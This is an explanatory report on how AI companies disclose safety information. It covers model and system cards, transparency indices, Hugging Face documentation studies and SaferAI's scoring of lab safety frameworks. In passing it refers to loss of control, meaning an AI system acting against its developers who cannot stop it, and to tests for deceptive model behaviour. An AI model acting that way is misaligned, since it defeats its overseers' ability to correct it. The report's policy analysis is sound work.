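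Ding finds that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident, even though they provoke the rival, if a laboratory publishes only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory wouldn't issue a warning that increased its own risk. But the reduction is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory also gains publicity from the warning, so it matters whether Altman's description was fair. A laboratory could instead report confidentially to defenders, which in Ding's model makes the rival less likely to speed up.

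Ding doesn't test this theory on data. In the model, a warning proves the danger is real and contains no other information about the laboratory's progress, whereas Anthropic published performance figures alongside its own warning. The result also depends on the rival having a realistic chance of catching up. If the lead were too large to close, news of it would discourage the rival, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to publish than others.

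Ding says public records can't establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is evidence that companies react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. But those rumors included no safety warning, and no proof of a danger that might have made OpenAI hesitate.

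### Counting the missing disclosures

The largest count of missing disclosures covers China. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The nine were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report on the study, gives these figures:

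| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

These figures show how little the public can learn about the models, but not how much testing the developers did. The companies could have run tests privately, as the China Economic Review notes. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 also require providers of many public chatbots to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator, which doesn't normally publish the results.

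In at least one case, a research institute tested AI models, but readers couldn't match most of the results to a model. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that the state-backed institute CAICT released evaluations of 15 models in July 2025. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated nine of the 15 as medium risk, but according to ChinAI most of the reported results are anonymized, so a customer choosing between DeepSeek and Alibaba would learn little from them.

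Counting releases also overstates how many times companies separately decided not to publish. Alibaba, for example, releases its Qwen models in many sizes and versions, and a developer might reasonably test the largest and skip a small variant. Without the same count for American developers, a reader can't tell from the 3.6% whether Chinese companies disclose unusually little.

When almost every developer is silent, a reader can't infer much about any one of them from its silence. Suppose half of these releases came from careful developers. Even if those included all 44 releases with some safety disclosure, the assumption most favorable to disclosure, silence would lower the probability that a developer is careful only from 50% to 47%.

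### Late and missing cards in the United States

Silence is more informative when similar companies usually publish. Leading American developers normally release a card with a major model, but in 2025 three of them launched models without one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental, and within days made it available to free users of its app. It didn't publish a model card until mid-April. Before then, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google hadn't published a card because the release was experimental. She said the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when it made the model generally available.

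OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it wouldn't get a separate card because it was "not a frontier model". But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o, which did have a card. OpenAI also decides which of its own models count as frontier models.

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and described it as the most intelligent model in the world. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the company in public for publishing no system card. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, though he didn't give the results. xAI published a model card on August 20, six weeks after the launch.

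Google and xAI had both reportedly run tests, so readers could rule out Dye's explanation that the company had no evidence. They couldn't tell whether the cause was slow paperwork, fear of informing competitors or a result that the company preferred to publish after the excitement of the launch. Both companies eventually published, which makes it less likely that they were hiding something disastrous, but anyone who chose one of their models in the first weeks did so without the card.

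## How complete are model cards and system cards?

A published card can still leave out most of what a reader wants to know. The best-known checklist for measuring these gaps comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team launched in October 2023. (A foundation model is a large model, such as those behind chatbots, that companies can adapt to many uses.) The team scores companies, not single documents, so a company can earn points with a system card, a privacy policy or a report written for the index.

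### How the index works

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and each yes earns one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into building a model, such as data, computing power and labor. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release. One indicator covers whether the company tested the model's risks before release and published the results at release. Another covers how much clean water the final training run used. Both are worth one point, so the total measures openness in general more than openness about safety.

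In 2023 the Foundation Model Transparency Index team searched the web for public information about ten companies. The next year it asked companies for reports because a web search could miss information and gave companies no chance to disclose anything new, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). Fourteen of the 19 companies it approached wrote a report on all 100 indicators. In 2025 only seven of 23 did. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the research center behind the index, puts the fall in participation at 74% to 30%.

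For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) themselves wrote the reports on six more companies, including Anthropic and xAI, with an AI agent helping in the search. For an average company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight. An ordinary customer is unlikely to find a statement that specialists can overlook after weeks of work.

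Two members of the team score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. A company earned no point if it disclosed nothing on an indicator, but it did earn one if it said it lacked the information and named the supplier that had it. For example, a developer that rents its computers could earn a point on energy use this way.

Before publication, the team sends each company its draft scores with the reasons, and the company can contest the scores, correct a mistake or disclose more. In 2025 companies had a week to give a first response, and many then exchanged emails and held video meetings with the team. On average, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and their scores rose by 9.7 points, though AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, gained 19 points.

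This process has made companies publish information they had kept private, on an average of 16.6 indicators each in 2024. But it also makes a company's score depend partly on how much work the company puts into the index. In 2025 the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Some of that gap comes from facts that outsiders can't look up, such as how a company organizes its staff. On six indicators where the evidence has to be public, the first group still averaged 4.6 points and the second 3.5, so the companies that cooperated were probably somewhat more open to begin with.

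### The scores from 2023 to 2025

| Edition | Companies | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 12 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 33 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 14 | 40.7 | 95 |

Scores varied widely around the 2025 average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Writer, which sells AI to businesses, scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66. The other ten companies averaged less than 30, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

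Members of the team announced the results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article for Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI). They pointed to Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18. They also mentioned that the criteria had changed, which matters a great deal for the 17-point fall in the average. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new. The team rewrote, split or merged the rest, and made several of them stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 for describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

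The companies included also changed between editions. The average for the nine that appeared in both fell six points, from 55 to 49, compared with 17 points overall. Most of the remaining fall came from the change in companies. The five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

Even the two largest drops in score, Mistral's and Meta's, have different explanations. In 2024 the team scored Mistral on a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) anyone could download. In 2025 the team scored a closed Mistral model, and Mistral didn't write a report. Meta wrote a report but had published no technical report for Llama 4, and it lost points in all three parts of the index.

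Better evidence of a decline is that companies stopped disclosing some facts they used to give. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described how the company used reviewers and automated detection to catch misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned offenders. The card for the later o3 model had much less on the subject. The index does not show how many points of the fall came from companies withdrawing information.

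### The topics companies avoid

The thirteen companies earned only 15% of the available points on the properties of their training data, 25% on how people use their models, 26% on computing power and 29% on the models' effects on the economy and society. Stanford HAI calls the whole industry opaque on these four subjects.

Companies tend to list risks and safeguards without reporting test results for them. Nine of the 13 companies listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Twelve published tests of what their models could do. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into the model, and three reported how well those safeguards worked. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't rule out that the training data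 included some of the answers.

The total score can easily mislead a reader who cares mainly about safety. OpenAI scored 35 overall and Meta 31, but OpenAI earned 60% of the points on risks and 80% of those on safeguards, while Meta earned 20% on risks and none on safeguards. Anthropic earned the same percentages as OpenAI in both categories. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI earned any points on computing power or the properties of its training data, which lowered their totals.

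### What thousands of cards contain

The index covers a handful of famous companies. Researchers have studied documentation on a much larger scale using Hugging Face, a model-sharing site with more than three million models from companies, universities and individuals.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that fewer than half of the models there had a card. Developers rarely filled in the sections on limitations and environmental impact. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites similar results from Pepe and colleagues, who found that 14% of 159,000 models disclosed their training data and 18% gave information on bias. More models now have a card. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found a card file for 66.4% of the models on the site in September 2026, but didn't check whether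 the files contained anything meaningful.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards from Hugging Face, sorting their contents into 11 categories and marking each category as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, 60% bias and fairness, 60% unsuitable uses, and 20% interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its answers. The cards often mentioned safety tests, bias and limitations but seldom discussed them in detail.

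Even finding the same item in two cards was hard, because the 100 cards used 947 different section headings. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

Mamirov and colleagues then built an automated system to score the public documentation of 50 models, including the latest from the leading companies. It searches public sources for each item on a weighted list, in which safety tests and severe risks account for 45% of the total score. Three language models judge the results by majority vote. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. The models lost 148 of the 200 points available for tests of deceptive behavior, 124 of 200 for made-up facts and 116 of 200 for child safety. Several large developers scored about 80% overall, including xAI, which had tied for last in Stanford's index.

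Another large study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), relies entirely on software to read the documentation. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable record of what a model consists of and where it came from. The study used an open-source tool from the OWASP GenAI Security Project to generate one for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool also scores each record's completeness out of 100.

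The average score of 54 makes the documentation look more complete than it was. Every record gets 20 points for technical fields that are always present, and more for things like the model's name and a link to its page. A model at the bottom of the range in all five parts of the score would still have 49.1 points, or 46.6 after a penalty for missing information. The lowest score in the sample was 46.6, about eight points below the average. Models averaged only 19.5% on the part of the score that covers the contents of the model card.

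| Item in the record | Share of 97,940 models |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| License | 73.1% |
| Training or other datasets | 39.4% |
| Training settings | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |

Erfan and colleagues also found that 99.99% of the records had a description, but only 211 of them (0.22%) had one that went beyond placeholder text. A simple completeness check would have counted the description as present for nearly every model.

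The method can also undercount what model cards disclose. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. Intended use has been a standard part of model cards from the start, so the tool probably failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limits may affect which fields appear. The figures for limitations and safety may be too low for the same reason.

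How much safety information researchers find depends heavily on where and how they look for it:

| Study | Sample | Method | Models with some safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | Search for safety-related terms | 75% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Sorting the contents of each card into categories | About 65% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | Software that looks for a safety-risk assessment | 10% |

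The samples differ, so the method isn't the only cause of the gap. But a search for terms will overcount safety reporting. A developer who writes that a model "may generate harmful content" has used a safety term without reporting a test, and Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections consist of such disclaimers.

### Why safety information is thin

Some items are easier to fill in than others. A developer already knows the architecture of a model it built, and good capability scores attract users. Publishing risk results has no such commercial benefit, and Wan and colleagues suggest that it could expose a company to lawsuits from people its model has harmed. This would explain why twelve companies published capability tests and four published risk tests.

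A desire for secrecy is a better explanation for why developers don't disclose their training data and computing power. Copyright holders are suing several developers over the data they used, and competitors could learn from knowing how much computing power a developer used. Google also argues that details about its data would help attackers corrupt it. But secrecy explains less than companies imply. Eight of the 13 disclosed how they protect their models from theft, which one might expect them to be especially reluctant to discuss. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

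Mamirov and colleagues stress that good documentation is expensive because it takes dedicated staff and joint work by engineers, safety researchers and publicists. A student who uploads a model may have neither the money nor any safety tests to report. But a lack of money is a poor excuse for Meta, which scored less than half as much as AI21 Labs.

Companies seem to disclose more when their customers are in a position to ask for it. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, more than twice the average of the rest. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on part of the risk, so it has reason to demand answers before it signs a contract. People who download a free model have no contract to negotiate. Chae and colleagues counted governance-related terms in each of their 500 cards, a measure they call documentation depth, and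 compared the counts with downloads. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the counts (R² < 0.01).

The developer's identity was a much better guide. When Chae and colleagues used software to compare the cards' wording, those from the same developer tended to cluster. Meta's and Google's cards used many safety terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. Wan and colleagues likewise attribute much of the variation to companies' own choices. IBM earned every point for disclosing what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, although all three faced much the same industry pressures.

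A large sample of cards therefore reflects fewer separate decisions than it appears to, and the same was true of the count of Chinese releases. Qwen models made up 96 of the 500 models in the study.

The largest American developers also had similar scores in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but see little to gain from a very good one. If they are right, a reader can't learn much from the total scores about how these companies differ.

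### Document length

Page count is an unreliable measure of how much a company tested its models, although it is easy to check and a long card looks thorough. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had 244 pages, and its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September had more than 200, but this difference doesn't show that Anthropic tested the September models less. About forty pages of the September card are capability results, and publishing them separately would have made the card nearly a fifth shorter without removing anything from the safety chapters.

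Some long answers in the transparency index disclose nothing, while some short ones disclose what the team asked for. When OpenAI still named its computing provider, it did so in two words, "Microsoft Azure". In 2025 Google spent 96 words explaining why it wouldn't reveal how much computing power it had used, and earned no point. Anthropic's entry repeats a 15-word sentence, which calls the information proprietary, for 27 indicators. That is 405 words in total, nearly as long as a typical card for a popular model on Hugging Face. Wan and colleagues found that answers had grown longer over the years, partly because the team had asked for more detail and partly because companies had begun to explain their refusals.

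More popular models tend to have longer cards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, studied 66,909 models on Hugging Face and compared the most-downloaded tenth with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. But card lengths in the two groups overlap a good deal. In a random pair with one model from each group, the popular model would have the longer card only about 65% of the time.

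The extra words may have nothing to do with safety. Wu and colleagues found that popular models' cards had more code samples and more links to software and research papers, which help people run a model. They recorded 31 features of each model, but not whether its card mentioned a risk. Their result is also compatible with Chae and colleagues' finding that downloads and documentation depth are unrelated, because that study counted only governance terms and only among models that were already very popular. Users may well prefer a card that helps them get a model working and not care whether it discusses the dangers.

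## How specific are the companies' safety frameworks?

Safety frameworks consist mostly of promises, so specificity matters even more in them than in model cards. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, has examined the wording of twelve frameworks and scored them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised March 2026) reports a highest score of 34% and a median of 18%.

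### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues based 65 weighted criteria on standards from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored twelve companies on each one. They gave a reason for every score and quoted the wording it was based on, so readers can check it.

A company gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare mention and 25% for a partial answer. It gets 50% for a decent answer with important gaps, 75% or 90% for a thorough one, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

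Stelling and colleagues left system cards and research papers out of their scoring. A system card may describe a test that a company ran once, whereas a framework should commit the company to running it every time. A company's score will therefore be too low or too high if it does more or less than it promises.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA 16%, the coding startup Magic 11% and the South Korean internet company Naver 10%. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, came last with 8%. Each total is the average of four equally weighted parts:

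| Part of the score | What it covers | Median | Best company | Best wording combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and which test results trigger action | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | Security and safeguards, and checks that they work | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
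| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object and who audits | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best of the twelve companies' answers for each criterion. Its total would be 51%, almost three times the median.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. One researcher first scored three of the parts and another scored governance, then two colleagues reviewed all the scores. The paper also gives some figures inconsistently, such as OpenAI's governance score, which is 35% in one place and 39% in another. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third and has the best score on several governance criteria. But leaving G42 out would lower the 51% by less than two points, based on the paper's detailed scores.

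### The weakest areas

Companies scored worst on identifying risks nobody has thought of yet. They concentrate on a few known dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, and none scored above 10% for having a process to discover new dangers before release. OpenAI included such a process in an early version of its framework but later removed it.

The companies also scored poorly on saying how much risk they would accept, with none reaching 25%. Stelling and colleagues give a less than 1% chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year as an example of a good answer. xAI named a size of harm, over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI named a much larger one, but neither gave the probability it would tolerate. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

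Like SaferAI, the EU's code of practice calls for "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk. *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compares that demand with the companies' own wording.

The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. Anthropic promised to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with such risks but gave no plan for doing so. Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches.

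A framework can get a low total for leaving out risks as well as for vague wording. Cohere declined to cover biological weapons or loss of control because it considers the research on them immature, so it lost points on many criteria. It did promise to launch a model only if tests show no significant decline from earlier versions. "Significant" is open to interpretation, but someone could at least compare the old and new models on the same test.

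### The same subject in different words

One of the 65 criteria concerns how often a company repeats its tests for dangerous abilities. Anthropic scored 100% with a promise to run a new full assessment when a model's "effective compute" (roughly the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a model it had already trained. Amazon scored 0% with a promise to test "on an ongoing basis", including before release and before major updates that could meaningfully improve a model's abilities.

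Suppose Anthropic and Amazon each test a model in January, keep improving it, and haven't tested it again by September. Anthropic would have broken its promise, but Amazon could say that its testing is ongoing and that none of the updates was major.

Zero seems harsh, since SaferAI reserves that score for subjects a company doesn't mention, and Amazon mentioned this one. But even at 10%, Amazon would be far behind.

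METR's unscored comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows how the difference disappears when a reader only asks whether a subject is present. METR lists nine of the twelve companies as covering evaluation frequency, including these four:

| Company | When it promised to test again | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | 100% |
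| Naver | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | When a later version has "meaningful new capabilities" or performs materially better | 10% |
| Amazon | "On an ongoing basis" and before major updates | 0% |

OpenAI and Meta are also among METR's nine, and SaferAI gave both 0%. METR recorded completeness and SaferAI mostly scored specificity, so the two sources don't contradict each other. Their findings on halting development differ in the same way. METR counts Google DeepMind among eight companies that set conditions for halting, but SaferAI found no clear commitment to halt and so gave the company 10%.

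Anthropic received a perfect score for frequency, even though it noted in the same policy that it had lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Naver scored slightly less, although its schedule calls for testing every three months.

### Promises that are hard to break

Stelling and colleagues found several recurring kinds of wording that make a promise almost impossible to break or let the company judge for itself whether it has kept the promise.

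xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk is "material and unjustifiable". If xAI shuts the system down, it has done what it said it might do. If it leaves the system running, it hasn't broken its word either. "May consider" has the same effect. "As appropriate" and "if deemed necessary" are a little different, because they do state a condition, but the company judges whether the condition holds.

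*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, counts a sentence as a commitment if the company is its subject, whether the verb is "must", "may" or "consider". This rule makes sense for tracking changes because it catches a "must" that becomes a "may", but a simple count of commitments would not distinguish between a sentence with "must" and one with "may".

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and some of the wording became looser:

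| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: telling law enforcement about a danger | It would notify them "immediately" | "We may notify" |
| Google DeepMind: revising its argument that a model is safe | The argument "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: AI that speeds up AI research | Progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
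| Google DeepMind: who reviews decisions | Three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |

Stelling and colleagues point out that the companies may have changed their public wording but not their practice. They found no explanation for the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies made them because they had learned something or because they wanted more flexibility.

Some companies' promises depend on what competitors do. Meta promises to stop developing a model if it can't mitigate a critical risk, but a model counts as critical only if it "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Suppose Meta builds a model that could help someone carry out a devastating cyberattack, and a competitor then releases one that could help just as much. Meta's model would no longer be unique, so Meta could argue that the promise no longer applies, even though the model is as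 dangerous as before.

Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. To show that Anthropic had misused this clause, an outsider would need to know what both companies' models can do and how well each company protects them. As a condition of lowering its safeguards, Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate, which outsiders could observe more easily.

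The Frontier Model Forum defends this kind of clause, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. But if every company measures itself against the others, the standard for all of them falls when one lowers its own.

A promise to develop a safeguard later is also hard to break if it has no deadline, because nobody can say that the company is late. Anthropic promised to "develop plans" for auditing its security, and Google DeepMind offered "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". Google DeepMind's first framework had a target date for putting its measures in place, but the company later removed the date.

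Even a firm promise may depend on the judgment of the people it is meant to restrain. OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Under the scored version of Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model had reached a threshold.

### Exact wording and adequate protection

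Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored what companies say they will do and couldn't test whether it would work. A company can earn points for a clear threshold that is too high to protect anyone, such as a promise to stop development only when a model is able to kill a billion people. It can also earn points for hiring auditors who lack the necessary expertise.

Their criteria fall roughly into three groups, though the grouping here isn't theirs:

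| What the criterion concerns | Examples, with the highest score any company earned |
|---|---|
| Specificity | How often the company repeats its tests (100%); which security measures it will use (90%); a number that safeguards against misuse must reach (10%) |
| Adequacy | Proof that security measures are sufficient (50%); proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient (25%) |
| Organization | A risk committee of managers (90%); outside audits (90%); a strong commitment from leaders (50%) |

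Amazon described its security measures in nearly three pages, with details such as the encryption standard it uses, and scored 90% for defining them. It earned 50% for proof that they are enough, mainly by using mathematical methods to verify some critical software. It scored 0% for having an outside body verify that they are enough, so customers have to trust Amazon that the measures would stop a determined thief.

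Companies can earn some of the points for organization with statements that any of them could make. For example, xAI earned 50% for commitment from its leaders partly by writing that it "seriously considers safety and security". That criterion makes up less than 1% of the total, so it hardly affects the ranking.

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) had earlier proposed a way to assess adequacy more directly in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, when only four companies had published frameworks. The rubric has seven criteria, with 21 indicators to make them more concrete, and a grader gives each criterion one of six grades from A to F.

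Two of the criteria, credibility and robustness, concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it. The remaining two are transparency, where specificity mainly belongs, and external scrutiny.

The rubric's questions are closer to what a worried reader wants to know, but they are harder to answer consistently. Two experts could agree that Amazon gives no testing interval and still disagree about whether its framework is robust. Alaga and colleagues proposed the rubric without grading any companies. Stelling and colleagues object that terms like "robustness" don't specify which practices would satisfy them. They expect a framework that does well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader rubrics, but this remains a guess until someone grades the same frameworks with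 both methods.

### Is the field too young for exact promises?

In response to these low scores, companies can reasonably say that airlines and nuclear plants had decades to learn from accidents, whereas AI companies are writing rules for abilities that may not exist yet. A rule set too early may guard against the wrong thing. Stelling and colleagues accept much of this and call their standard aspirational.

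The 51% figure allows a rough test of the defense. The median company is 82 points short of a perfect score. Using the best wording already in use would earn it 33 of those points, while no company has earned the other 49. About 40% of the shortfall therefore concerns things that some company in the same young field has already written down.

The defense is strongest for risk analysis, where a framework combining the companies' best wording would still score only 28%. Companies may not yet have good methods for turning a test result into a probability of disaster. The defense is much weaker for governance, where the combined framework would score 75%. AI companies could appoint risk committees and internal auditors, which banks have long had, without a scientific breakthrough.

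On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues treat as leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The leaders could perhaps learn from the others, but the best-worded commitments may also have been easy to make. A promise to stop at a dangerous threshold hardly constrains a company whose models are nowhere near it, and Stelling and colleagues concede that companies behind the frontier may face less pressure to carry out what they write.

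Inexperience also doesn't explain why some wording became vaguer. xAI had already promised to notify law enforcement immediately, so it knew how to write that commitment. Google DeepMind dropped its numerical threshold for AI that speeds up research, but OpenAI has one for much the same danger. OpenAI's threshold is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

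GovAI, a research center on AI policy, makes a better argument for flexibility in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which discusses the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. In that version, the company gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. GovAI thinks, on balance, that a company should be honest about its constraints instead of maintaining promises it won't follow. This seems right as a point about information, because someone who relies on a promise the company won't keep is worse off than someone who knows there isn't one.

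But GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A company can be honest about its constraints and still be specific. For example, it can keep its freedom to decide while promising that a named committee will review each decision and that it will publish the reasons within 30 days. Anthropic explained its change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do for theirs.

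Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks serve internal learning better than outside accountability. Vague wording does less harm inside a company, where employees can ask what a phrase means, but much of what the frameworks lack would also help a company learn. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, which can show a company whether its staff follow its rules. Most had no clear way to add newly discovered risks to their plans.

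Companies may do these things privately. If so, outsiders can't learn about them from the frameworks, and the companies could have learned just as much without publishing anything. California and EU rules now rely on the frameworks, so regulators at least expect them to provide some accountability.

### Frameworks revised since the study

In SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues gave the highest score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that version with 3.0 in February 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a version 3.1.

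Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a different structure, with chapters on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said the revision was meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Under SaferAI's criteria, the rules for outside review might raise the policy's score, but the loss of the pause promise would probably lower it. SaferAI doesn't appear to have published new scores.

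The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reviews newer frameworks in less detail, as part of grading companies' overall safety practices. It credits the five leading companies with publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and calls Anthropic's comparatively detailed. But its reviewers thought the frameworks had "weak teeth", because some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes decisions. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that four of the five companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause.

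The index doesn't use SaferAI's 65 criteria, so it can't show whether the average framework has become more or less specific since the study. It does suggest that longer frameworks haven't closed all the gaps SaferAI found.

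## Do the scoring studies agree, and what do they measure?

If the scoring studies measure something real about AI companies, they should rank roughly the same companies highest. Stanford's transparency index scores only disclosure, while the broadest alternative, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), also grades what companies do.

### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), governance and accountability (4), information sharing (10), and existential safety (4). The last domain concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute collected evidence up to June 3 from public documents, news reports, safety tests and a survey that five of the companies answered. It then gave the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including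 the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

Reviewers gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (A is 4.0 and F is 0), averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains. The safety frameworks domain, with four indicators, therefore counts as much as the information sharing domain, with ten.

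Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66) and Mistral last with an F (0.33). In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's website still listed this edition as its latest.

The grades mix disclosure with conduct. Reviewers considered whether a company publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model), how its models do on safety tests, and whether it works with the military. They failed xAI on current harms partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Much of the evidence about conduct comes from the companies themselves. The institute concedes that it has to assume official reports are truthful and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

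Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own campaigns on AI policy. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organized, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another concerns how a company engages with proposed safety laws. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, but it is impossible to tell how many without the missing weights.

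### Comparing the two rankings

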